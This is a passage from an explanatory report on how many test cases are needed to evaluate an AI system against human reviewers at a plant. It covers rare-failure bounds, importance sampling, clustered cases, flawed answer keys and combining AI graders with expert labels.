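This is smallest when n = √(N × A/c). In the plant's example, A is half of 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0368. If establishing the right answer to one report costs a twentieth as much as a wrong decision, the best test for 10,000 target cases uses about 86 known-answer cases. An exact calculation gives about 80, because errors come in whole numbers. With 100 times as many target cases, the plant would need only about ten times as many known-answer cases.

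In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) proved a general version of this result for trials that choose a treatment for all later patients. It holds for a broad family of outcomes, including success or failure, when the number of patients is large and the prior has a mathematically convenient form. The expected benefit of treating a patient in the trial must also be no greater than that of giving the best treatment outside it, since otherwise the trial should never end. In one example with 100 patients in total, the best trial had nine. In another, a trial of 102 patients had a 39% chance of recommending a treatment that fell just short of being worthwhile, but a 99.9% chance of recommending a very good one.

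The rule fails when there are too few future cases to justify the cost of a trial. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* gives an example in which no trial was worth running for fewer than about 3,000 patients, and the best choice was to approve the treatment on prior belief alone. For an AI system, the number of target cases may also be smaller than it seems, because developers often replace models. If the plant expected a new version after three months, it should count 2,500 reports instead of 10,000, which would halve the best test size to about 43 cases.

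The exact number also depends on the prior. In *How Much to Experiment?*, Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026) studied trials that split their subjects equally between two options and then give everyone else the apparent winner. Without assuming a particular prior, they found that, under their approximation, any trial using up to a third of the population could be the right size, and any larger trial is always worse than one using exactly a third. That limit would apply if the plant split live reports equally between people and the system, because half of those reports would go to the worse judge, but a test on old reports avoids this harm.

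### A fixed limit or the current human standard?

The calculations so far compare the system with the people now doing the job. The main argument for this comparison is that rejecting a system also has consequences. If the plant requires an error rate of 5% or less and rejects a system that is wrong on 6% of reports, it keeps reviewers who make 200 more errors per 10,000 reports than the system would. Manski accepts that the burden of proof may belong on a new treatment when the existing one is known to work well, but objects to placing it there automatically. In an early COVID-19 trial, 19 of 99 patients given a drug combination died, compared with 25 of 100 given standard care. The investigators reported "no benefit" because the difference was not statistically significant, although it was highly uncertain how well standard care worked for the new disease.

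The argument for a fixed limit is that current performance may be unacceptable, so matching it would not make a plant safe. A cheap system may also handle far more cases than people did. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an invented example of a system that issues refunds. One action in 100 is unsafe and costs $200, and the company will tolerate losses of $300,000 a year. At 300 actions a day, the expected loss is $219,000 a year. At 1,644 a day, it is $1.2 million, so the company would have to prevent about 75% of the unsafe actions. The error rate is the same at both volumes, but the highest rate the company can tolerate falls from about 1.4% to 0.25%.

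Srivastava's framework requires a system to meet a risk limit, however much value it adds, and also to improve on the present process. This is sensible where an accident could be catastrophic. Where errors are limited and reversible, a fixed limit stricter than current human performance needs justification, because it can rule out a system that makes fewer errors than people do. Either way, the plant has to measure its reviewers' error rate as carefully as the system's. If the reviewers made 8 errors in 100 reports, the exact 95% interval for their true error rate runs from about 3.5% to 15%.

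### How the non-inferiority margin drives the number

No finite test can prove that a system is exactly as good as people, so researchers set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest amount by which the system may be worse and still be acceptable. The system passes if the upper confidence bound on how much its error rate exceeds the human rate is below the margin.

If people and the system judge the same reports, the number needed for 95% confidence and 80% power is approximately

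n = 6.18 × (D − d²) / (m + d)²

Here m is the margin, d is how much lower the system's true error rate is than the human rate, and D is the share of reports on which either the system or the human is wrong, but not both. The 6.18 comes from the chosen confidence and power. The table assumes that people are wrong on 8% of reports. It also assumes that D is 10% if the system is also wrong on 8%, and 9% if the system is wrong on 5%.

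| Margin | Reports needed if the system is also wrong on 8% | Reports needed if it is wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 390 | 110 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 220 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 340 |
| 0 points | no number is enough | 610 |

If a system is only as accurate as people, halving the margin quadruples the number of reports needed. A system that is clearly more accurate than people needs far fewer, because its true error rate is further below the limit.

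A wider margin reduces the number of cases the test needs, so the plant needs a reason for the margin other than easier testing. It can use expected loss. If the system saves enough staff time per 100 reports to offset two additional wrong decisions, a margin of two percentage points is justified, and the maximum acceptable error rate rises from 8% to 10%. If the system brings no other benefit, the plant has no reason to accept a higher error rate. The plant should also compare each replacement system with the original human error rate. Otherwise, three replacements, each two points worse than the last, could raise the error rate from 8% to 14% while passing every test.

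## How many cases are needed when the errors that matter are rare?

A 5% bar may suit ordinary mistakes, such as stopping the plant over a faulty gauge, but it is too lenient for mistakes such as keeping the plant running when a report describes the first signs of an explosion. If the system made that second mistake on even one report in 1,000, the plant would face ten such mistakes a year. The rule that gave 59 reports for the 5% bar also works for much lower bars, at the same 95% confidence.

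| Highest acceptable error rate | Errors at 10,000 reports a year | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500 a year | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 a year | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 a year | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in ten years | 299,572 |

To show that the system makes the dangerous mistake no more than once a year, the plant would need three years of reports, all with settled answers. Even then, it would reject many good systems. A system with half the permitted error rate gets through 29,956 cases without an error only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate does so 74% of the time.

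### The driving example

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same rule to self-driving cars, with each mile as a case. In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

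Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the zero-error rule requires only about 4 million miles for injuries. That is a minimum because it assumes the cars injure nobody in that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not provide enough evidence of safety for either deaths or injuries.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now reached 271 million driverless miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). That is almost RAND's distance, but Waymo has carried paying passengers since 2018, so it gathered this evidence largely after deployment. RAND's figure also assumes that nobody dies and that the software stays the same throughout. With a single death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The same miles provide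 much more evidence about common events such as injury crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer of these than human drivers would have had over that distance.

### How far a clean result can move belief

The zero-error rule depends on how often a bad system would pass. Kaur also takes into account how often a good one would. Her comparison is between a system that fails at an unacceptable rate p and one that fails at an acceptable rate, r times p. If n independent cases produce no failures, the *likelihood ratio* is

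Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is bad by Λ gives the new odds. If the system makes no errors on 520 cases, the unacceptable error rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, Λ is 0.77. An initial 50% probability that the system is bad then falls only to 44%. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is again half that, the same score lowers the probability to 7%.

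Kaur calls the most that one result can shift the odds, within a fixed testing budget, the *evidential ceiling*. A perfect score is the strongest evidence of safety that a test can give, and no regrouping or rescoring of the same results can raise the ceiling. To multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ, such as 0.1 for a tenfold cut, a tester needs

n ≥ ln(τ) / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln(τ) / [p(1 − r)]

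With r at one half, this gives the following numbers of cases.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds that the system is bad | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The stakes determine which row applies. If deploying a bad system is 100 times as harmful as delaying a good one, and the system is equally likely to be good or bad before testing, the tester needs the hundredfold cut in the odds that it is bad.

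Kaur assumes that the largest feasible test has 100,000 cases. With a test that size, a clean result can halve the odds only if the unacceptable rate is above about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, she recommends that developers stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Her assumption is reasonable where a program can mark the answers, but 100,000 is far too high for the plant, whose investigators have to settle each report by hand. With 2,000 settled reports, the limit would be about 1 in 1,400.

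One failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a perfect score, depending on the rate in question. The odds that the system is bad after 520 cases, again with r = 1/2, change as follows.

| Unacceptable rate | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
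| 1 in 10,000 | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.9 |

In the first two rows, a single failure is actually evidence in the system's favour. A system that fails on 1 in 100 cases should fail about five times in 520, so one failure is fewer than expected. The two results carry equal weight at a rate of about

ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

which is 1 in 750 for 520 cases and about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 cases. Below this crossing point, one observed failure says more than a clean sheet would have said. It still cannot do more than double the odds in this example, because the acceptable system also fails, half as often. If an acceptable system would make the mistake only a hundredth as often as a bad one, a single failure could raise the odds almost a hundredfold. And where the question is whether a system is capable of a certain mistake at all, one reproduced failure nearly settles it, while a clean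 sheet says almost nothing.

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight suites that developers use to test model safety, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight contain the 299 cases that the zero-error rule requires for a failure rate of 1 in 100 prompts, but none contains the 2,995 required for 1 in 1,000. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of completing a suite of 520 prompts without a failure, and a 12% chance of doing so on the largest suite. At 1 in 10,000, those chances are 95% and 81%. Kaur assumed these failure rates and did not measure them.

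The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, the smallest suite has a 15% chance of detecting the difference and the largest has a 59% chance. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. These results reflect the suites' sizes, not their quality, since the suites measure different things. One, for example, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

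### Why very high reliability needs other evidence

Aviation faced this problem long before self-driving cars did. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND study cites neither of its two predecessors in aerospace. One of them, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), considers a requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

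Their argument begins with a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who started with no idea of its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a period without failure gives only even odds of another just as long. Engineers would have to watch the program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to have even odds of another billion. At the plant, three years of reports without the dangerous mistake would give an even chance of three more such years.

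Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If the plant's engineers changed the system's prompt after an error on report 20,000, they could not simply continue the count from 20,001, because the earlier results would have come from a different system.

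Very high confidence must therefore come largely from what people know before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources of such knowledge. A good record for the development method helps only a little. If the method has succeeded on all ten earlier projects and nothing else is known, the probability that it fails on the next is still 1 in 12. Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini judged it still too little for the strictest requirements.

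Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing people can do. They reject some later writers' reading of the earlier paper as setting a numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was less about the number of cases than about whether the test equipment and the answer key could be trusted.

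### Combining a modest claim with failure-free operation

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argued in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that expert judgment would remain an important part of assessing software, because much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. The method in the previous section, called *conservative Bayesian inference*, combines such a judgment with test results using the least favourable prior. The judgment is a probability θ that the error rate is at or below some goal ε.

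Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to RAND's problem. Their imaginary manufacturer aims for cars 100 times as safe as human drivers and is 90% confident, before any road test, of having succeeded. It wants to reach 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The least favourable prior puts a 90% probability on a fatality rate exactly at the goal and 10% on a rate just above the human one. The odds in favour of the cars are then 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. After n miles without a death, they have grown by a factor of about e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human rate, so the manufacturer needs

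n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

This comes to 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the manufacturer has only 10% confidence at the start, it needs 476 million miles. With 50% confidence, the formula gives about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

Most of the confidence in the 69-million-mile case comes from the prior. Cars just as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death, so the road test only about doubles the odds. The conclusion is only as good as the reasons for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from a simple safety mechanism, separate from the machine learning, that stops the car and that engineers can check by conventional methods.

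For the plant, the claim might be that the system makes the dangerous mistake on no more than 1 report in 1,000, with a goal of 1 in 10,000. If the assessor can justify 90% confidence that the system meets the goal, 830 reports without that mistake are enough, compared with 2,995 under the zero-error rule. With 50% confidence, about 3,270 are needed, and with 10%, about 5,710. No number of reports can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has not specified how likely error rates below the goal are, and the least favourable prior gives them no probability.

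### Testing where failures are likely

Most cases in a random sample are easy reports that almost any system gets right. *Importance sampling* draws more of the kinds of cases where the system tends to fail, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this.

Suppose the plant's system makes the dangerous mistake only on reports where two sensors disagree. These reports are 1% of the total, and the system gets 5% of them wrong, so its overall rate of dangerous mistakes is 1 in 2,000. A random sample of 2,000 reports would contain about one failure, which is too few for a useful estimate. If the engineers instead draw half of the 2,000 from reports with disagreeing sensors, they should see about 50 failures. Because this samples those reports at 50 times their normal frequency, each failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure when the engineers calculate the overall rate. The estimate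 is still about 1 in 2,000, but it is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to language models. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one error in 100,000. Estimating that error rate with a standard error of a tenth of its size would take about 10 million randomly sampled cases. The researchers varied the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models and took a majority vote over several answers to each question.

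The errors clustered strongly. On one problem, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers' procedure starts with random versions of a problem, notes which names and numbers occur in the failures, makes those more likely in the next batch, and repeats this for ten rounds. It also keeps some ordinary random sampling so that every version can still be drawn.

At best, the method matched the precision of random sampling with 156 times fewer cases. Most gains were far smaller, often between twofold and tenfold, and a few settings showed no gain. The 156-fold gain came with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote, the gain for the same model and problem was only about 1.1-fold. Voting removes random slips but leaves the errors that a model makes consistently.

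Where the models failed often enough to measure, their error rates ranged from about 0.03% to 2.6%, well above the 0.001% that five-nines accuracy allows. The method could still distinguish models that look identical on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

The method gains little unless failures concentrate on a few inputs that the tester can describe and generate. It can also miss a second kind of failure. If the plant's system also fails on 1 in 10,000 of the reports where the sensors agree, the 1,000 such reports left in the engineers' sample have only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Also, a computer can work out the right answer to every version of the mathematics problems, but it can't do this for incident reports.

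A tester can also write hard cases without estimating how often such cases occur. Kaur's likelihood ratio still applies if the tester replaces p and rp with the probabilities that a bad system and a good one fail a hard case. If these are 90% and 10%, a single pass divides the odds that the system is bad by nine. Passing about 4,400 ordinary cases would have the same effect when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000. But if a good system would fail 85% of the time and a bad one still 90%, a pass divides the odds by only 1.5.

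Kaur's two percentages are illustrations, and the value of a hard case depends on knowing the real figures. She proposes measuring the first on a reference system known to have the fault. The second is harder to establish because it requires a system known to be acceptable. The tester must also count a hundred attempts as one trial if each builds on the one before.

Engineers in other fields can infer that a structure that survives an overload will hold under a normal load. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this reasoning applies to software, which fails more often from particular combinations of events than from too much of any one stress. They considered stress testing more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability.

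### Extrapolating from near-failures

Importance sampling needs actual failures, but a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 can work without any. Schwarzer and Niekum explain and test it in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). The tester gives every case a risk score that measures how close the system came to failing, such as the probability it assigned to a harmful answer. On a suitable scale, the logarithm of the share of cases above a score often falls almost linearly as the score rises. The tester fits a line to the highest scores, typically the top ten, and extends it to rarer cases.

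At the plant, 1 report in 10 might score above 2, 1 in 100 above 4, and 1 in 1,000 above 6. The line then predicts that 1 in 10,000 will score above 8 and 1 in 100,000 above 10. If the system makes the dangerous mistake whenever the score passes 9, the engineers should expect it on about 1 report in 32,000, although they have never seen it happen.

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the observed scores and that the sample includes the kinds of case that will produce the highest scores in use. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest score were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the highest score among 2,050 messages was about 60 times the forecast made from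 250 others.

Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its near-failures better predict its failures. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of cases into a small sample and a large remainder, forecast the remainder's highest scores from the sample, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. The most dangerous requests made up 0.32% of the total, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Retraining cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6.

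In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained traps. Retraining cut the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15. A simple correction to the forecasts afterwards raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

The retraining requires risk scores for sets of cases as large as the deployment being forecast, so it suits a developer who will make many later forecasts from small samples. A plant that buys a finished system usually cannot retrain it. If the system's scores on common reports carry little information about its scores on rare ones, forecasts from common reports alone will be unreliable.

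## When is a case worth more or less than one case?

The calculations so far require every known-answer case to be independent and its answer to be correct. Suppose instead that 60 of the plant's settled reports come from only 12 incidents, with five reports on each, and that the system always gets all five right or all five wrong. The test then has only 12 independent cases. A system that is wrong on 5% of reports would get a perfect score 54% of the time, compared with 5% if the 60 reports were independent.

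The *effective number of cases* is the number of independent cases with correct answer keys that would give the same precision as the actual set. Wrong answer keys and cases that share a source lower it. Spreading cases evenly over sources, or adding grades from a second AI system, can raise it.

### Cases that share a source

Most related cases overlap less than these. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures the overlap. It is 0 if cases from the same source are as independent as any others, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. If each source supplies m cases, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent cases by a factor called the *design effect*:

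1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of cases is the actual number divided by the design effect. With 10 sources of 10 cases each and a ρ of 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the 100 cases are worth about 13 independent ones.

| How 100 cases are arranged | Effective number if ρ = 0.74 | Effective number if ρ = 0.037 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sources, 1 case each | 100 | 100 |
| 50 sources, 2 cases each | 57 | 96 |
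| 20 sources, 5 cases each | 25 | 87 |
| 10 sources, 10 cases each | 13 | 75 |

Cases from a single source are together worth at most 1/ρ independent cases, however many there are. That limit is 1.35 when ρ is 0.74. If the plant has records of only 10 incidents, and reports on the same incident overlap that much, all the reports together are worth at most 13.5 independent ones. The effective number is only a rough guide for a zero-error test, because the chance of a perfect score also depends on how the errors cluster.

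Miller introduced AI evaluators to the *clustered standard error*, a method from social science that widens the usual error bar to account for overlap between cases from the same source. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error bar was three times as wide as the usual one. The effective number of cases is the actual number divided by the square of that ratio, so those questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, had a ratio of 1.88, so its 2,500 questions were worth about 700.

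Repeated answers to one question are also related cases. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Asking each question four times then halves the variance of the average score, as doubling the number of questions would. Further repetition can never reduce the variance more than tripling the number of questions would. Repetition only averages out randomness in a system's answers, so it doesn't help if the system always gives the same answer to a question.

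### Predicting the loss before a test

Both values of ρ in the table come from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which examined whether earlier results could predict how much precision a test would lose if it used fewer sources. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics problems into templates and varies the names and numbers. Qiu had a small language model answer 20 variants of each of 250 templates, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and compared the scores.

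With 100 templates and one variant of each, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, so the scores of two equally good systems could easily differ by ten points. The usual 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both designs, but it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten.

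To predict this loss, Qiu estimated ρ from templates based on 15 of the original problems and tested the prediction on templates based on the other 85. The design effect alone gave a predicted 2.77-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the actual increase was 3.52-fold. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of sources, whereas the 100-template sets used up a large share of the available templates and so varied less than expected. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49-fold. These figures are medians over 20 random splits of the problems, and the error in a single split ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high. With pilots of only six problems, errors were typically between 38% too low and 20% too high.

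A pilot can also be used to correct the interval after the test. In the ten-template design, multiplying the usual interval's width by the square root of the design effect estimated from the pilot raised coverage to 93%. Resampling whole templates from the test gave only 85% coverage, because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ.

Qiu's second experiment used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Earlier systems' results are public, so the experiment needed no new pilot. A typical system's average score on 40 tasks from two projects had 1.25 times the standard deviation of its average on 40 tasks drawn at random, so the 40 tasks were worth about 26 random ones. Results from ten other systems predicted a ratio of 1.27, and results from only three were nearly as accurate. Five tasks from each of eight projects gave a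 slightly smaller standard deviation than 40 random tasks and were worth about 43, because the even spread kept any project from dominating by chance. But giving every project the same chance of selection, whatever its size, also lowered the average score by three to four points, a bias that the design effect does not measure.

The plant can't assume that another system's ρ applies to its own, since ρ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across systems on SWE-bench. It also can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because it can't tell whether errors cluster until some occur. The safest plan is to draw one report per incident, so the zero-error rule for a 5% bar requires 59 incidents. If the plant runs a pilot, it should keep all reports on the same incident in either the pilot or the test. Qiu's first analysis separated the templates by difficulty level, so most of the pilot's original problems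 reappeared in the test in an easier or harder version.

### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose the system is wrong on 2% of reports and the answer key is wrong on 3%, independently of each other. With only two possible answers, the system and the key agree when both are wrong. If e is the system's error rate, k the key's and b the share of reports on which both are wrong, they disagree on

e + k − 2b

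of reports. Here b is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, so the disagreement rate is about 4.9%. The system's chance of passing the 59-report test falls from 30% to 5%. Even a perfect system would pass only 17% of the time.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose the investigators who wrote the key relied on a faulty pressure gauge, and the system relies on the same readings. If the key is wrong on 3% of reports and the system is wrong on 6%, including those same 3%, the system disagrees with the key on only 3%. Its chance of passing rises from 3% to 17%, although its true error rate is above the bar.

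Error rates of this size are common in the answer keys of AI benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors. Such errors are concentrated among the cases that systems fail. In the example with independent mistakes, errors in the key cause 60% of the disagreements. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found almost the same share in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to a later human relabelling, 11.1% of the images in the validation set were mislabelled, compared with 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. The chance that all 66 got an image wrong was about 12 times as high for a mislabelled image as for a correctly labelled one.

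This weakens the argument for building a test out of whatever current systems get wrong. Only 11% of the images that every classifier failed on showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of image such a test is meant to find. A plant that collects difficult reports this way should have experts determine the correct answers again before using the reports.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 152 questions, taken from three physics benchmarks, that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. Only four of the failures were real mistakes by the model. The other 148 were due to flawed questions, wrong keys or faulty automatic grading. On the physics part of another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed flawed questions and the researchers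 regraded the rest.

However, the physicists examined only questions the model had failed, so any question on which it had matched a wrong key stayed in the test and counted as correct. In the pressure-gauge example, engineers who rechecked only the disagreements would find nothing wrong with the key and would still estimate the system's error rate at 3% instead of 6%. They should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, without showing the experts the system's answer or the old key.

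Automatic screening can reduce this work but cannot replace it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of AI models' responses to flag suspicious benchmark items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. An answer key that is still wrong on 3% of cases is a serious problem for a system with a 5% bar.

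### Correcting for an imperfect key

If the engineers know how often the key is wrong, they can correct the score. Let d be the share of the system's answers that the key marks wrong, s the share of truly wrong answers that it marks wrong, and f the share of right answers that it marks wrong. The true error rate is then

e = (d − f) / (s − f)

With a yes/no key that is wrong on 3% of reports, s is 97% and f is 3%, so a disagreement rate of 4.9% gives a true error rate of (4.9% − 3%) / 94%, or about 2%. The formula is a form of the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. It also applies when an AI grader (a second AI system) marks the first one's answers.

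The correction assumes that s and f are accurate for this system and this kind of case. That assumption fails in the pressure-gauge example, where the key marks only half of the system's errors as wrong. A correction that used 97% and 3% would estimate the system's error rate at zero, which is further from the true 6% than the uncorrected score.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to the passing threshold instead of the score. At the plant, a true error rate of 5% corresponds to a disagreement rate of 3% + 0.94 × 5% = 7.7%, so the system passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that it disagrees with the key on fewer than 7.7% of reports. A system that is wrong on 2% of reports would need about 480 reports for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 234 if the key were perfect. Each report is therefore worth about half a report checked against a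 perfect key, even though the engineers know the key's error rate exactly.

In practice, they have to estimate s and f from cases that experts have checked. Feng and colleagues lower the pass limit to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. With 100 checked cases, including five system errors, their formula would lower the plant's limit from 7.7% to about 4.9%, no matter how many other cases the key covers. A system that is wrong on 2% of reports would then pass only about half the time.

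The correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together, because it divides by their difference, and dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the estimates. It can also mislead when testers reuse one system's rates for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI grader mark two models' answers to biology questions. The difference between s and f was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler found that using the same rates for both models could give a confident result in favour of the worse one. Testers therefore need expert-checked answers from each system they compare.

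Some cases, such as pathology slides on which specialists disagree, may have no settled answer to check against. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect sets of labels without any expert answers. Its method assumes that the labels' errors are independent after accounting for features such as the difficulty of the case. This is doubtful for AI graders trained on similar data, which may make the same mistakes, just as separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. The paper recommends expert labels when they are available and independence is in doubt.

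### Stretching expert labels with AI grades

An AI grader is more useful alongside experts than in place of them. Suppose the system has judged 2,000 reports. An AI grader marks all 2,000 decisions, and experts mark a random 100 of them. The engineers can then estimate the true error rate as

expert error rate + λ × (AI-graded error rate on all 2,000 − AI-graded error rate on the experts' 100)

where λ is the weight they give to the AI grades. If the experts find 4 errors, and the AI grader marks 7 of the same 100 decisions wrong but only 6% of all 2,000, the sample probably contained slightly more errors than usual. With λ set to 1, the estimate falls from 4% to 3%.

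*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method with a weight of 1, and *PPI++* (2023) added a weight chosen from the data. For a fixed weight, the estimate is right on average even if the AI grader is too harsh or too lenient, because that bias affects both AI-graded rates equally and cancels out. This works only if the cases the experts grade are a random sample.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) reaches nearly the same calculation by treating the expert ratings of unmarked reports as missing data. Its estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning that it remains valid if either the predictions of the missing ratings or the probability that experts rated each case is correct. Because the investigators set that probability themselves, the estimator is valid even if the AI grader predicts badly.

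Kim also works out how many expert reviews a study needs. Let n* be the number it would need without AI grades, N the number of AI grades, and R² the share of the variation in expert ratings that the AI grades predict. The number of expert reviews needed is

n = N × n* × (1 − R²) / (N − n* × R²)

If n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.7, the formula gives 64.5, so 65 expert reviews combined with the AI grades can replace 200 expert reviews. As the number of AI grades grows, the number of expert reviews needed falls toward n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

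| R² | Expert reviews needed with 2,000 AI grades | Floor with unlimited AI grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

The experts need slightly fewer reviews if they concentrate on the kinds of case that the AI grader predicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 cases and 0.3 for the other half. Sampling both halves equally takes about 101 reviews to match the precision of 200 reviews without the grader. The best split takes 94, with 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. The study has to fix these shares in advance because choosing cases in response to early results requires a different calculation.

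### Why agreement is not enough

Kim contrasts this approach with a common one, in which researchers compare an AI grader with experts on a convenience sample, find acceptable agreement, and then rely on the AI grades alone. That discards the information needed to correct the grader's bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that is right on 95% of answers can still overstate or understate the error rate by five points, which is as large as the plant's bar.

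Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, used an AI grader to study how models respond when users dispute their answers. They checked the grader against an expert's labels for 320 responses, then used it alone to label all 32,340. The grader agreed with the expert 97% of the time on whether the model had apologised. It found apologies in 33% of responses, but even if the 97% agreement held exactly for the full set, that figure could be off by almost three points. An error that size matters little for their findings but would matter a great deal for a 5% bar. The 320 responses were a random sample drawn from each part of the data, so the same labels, suitably weighted, could also have corrected the final figures.

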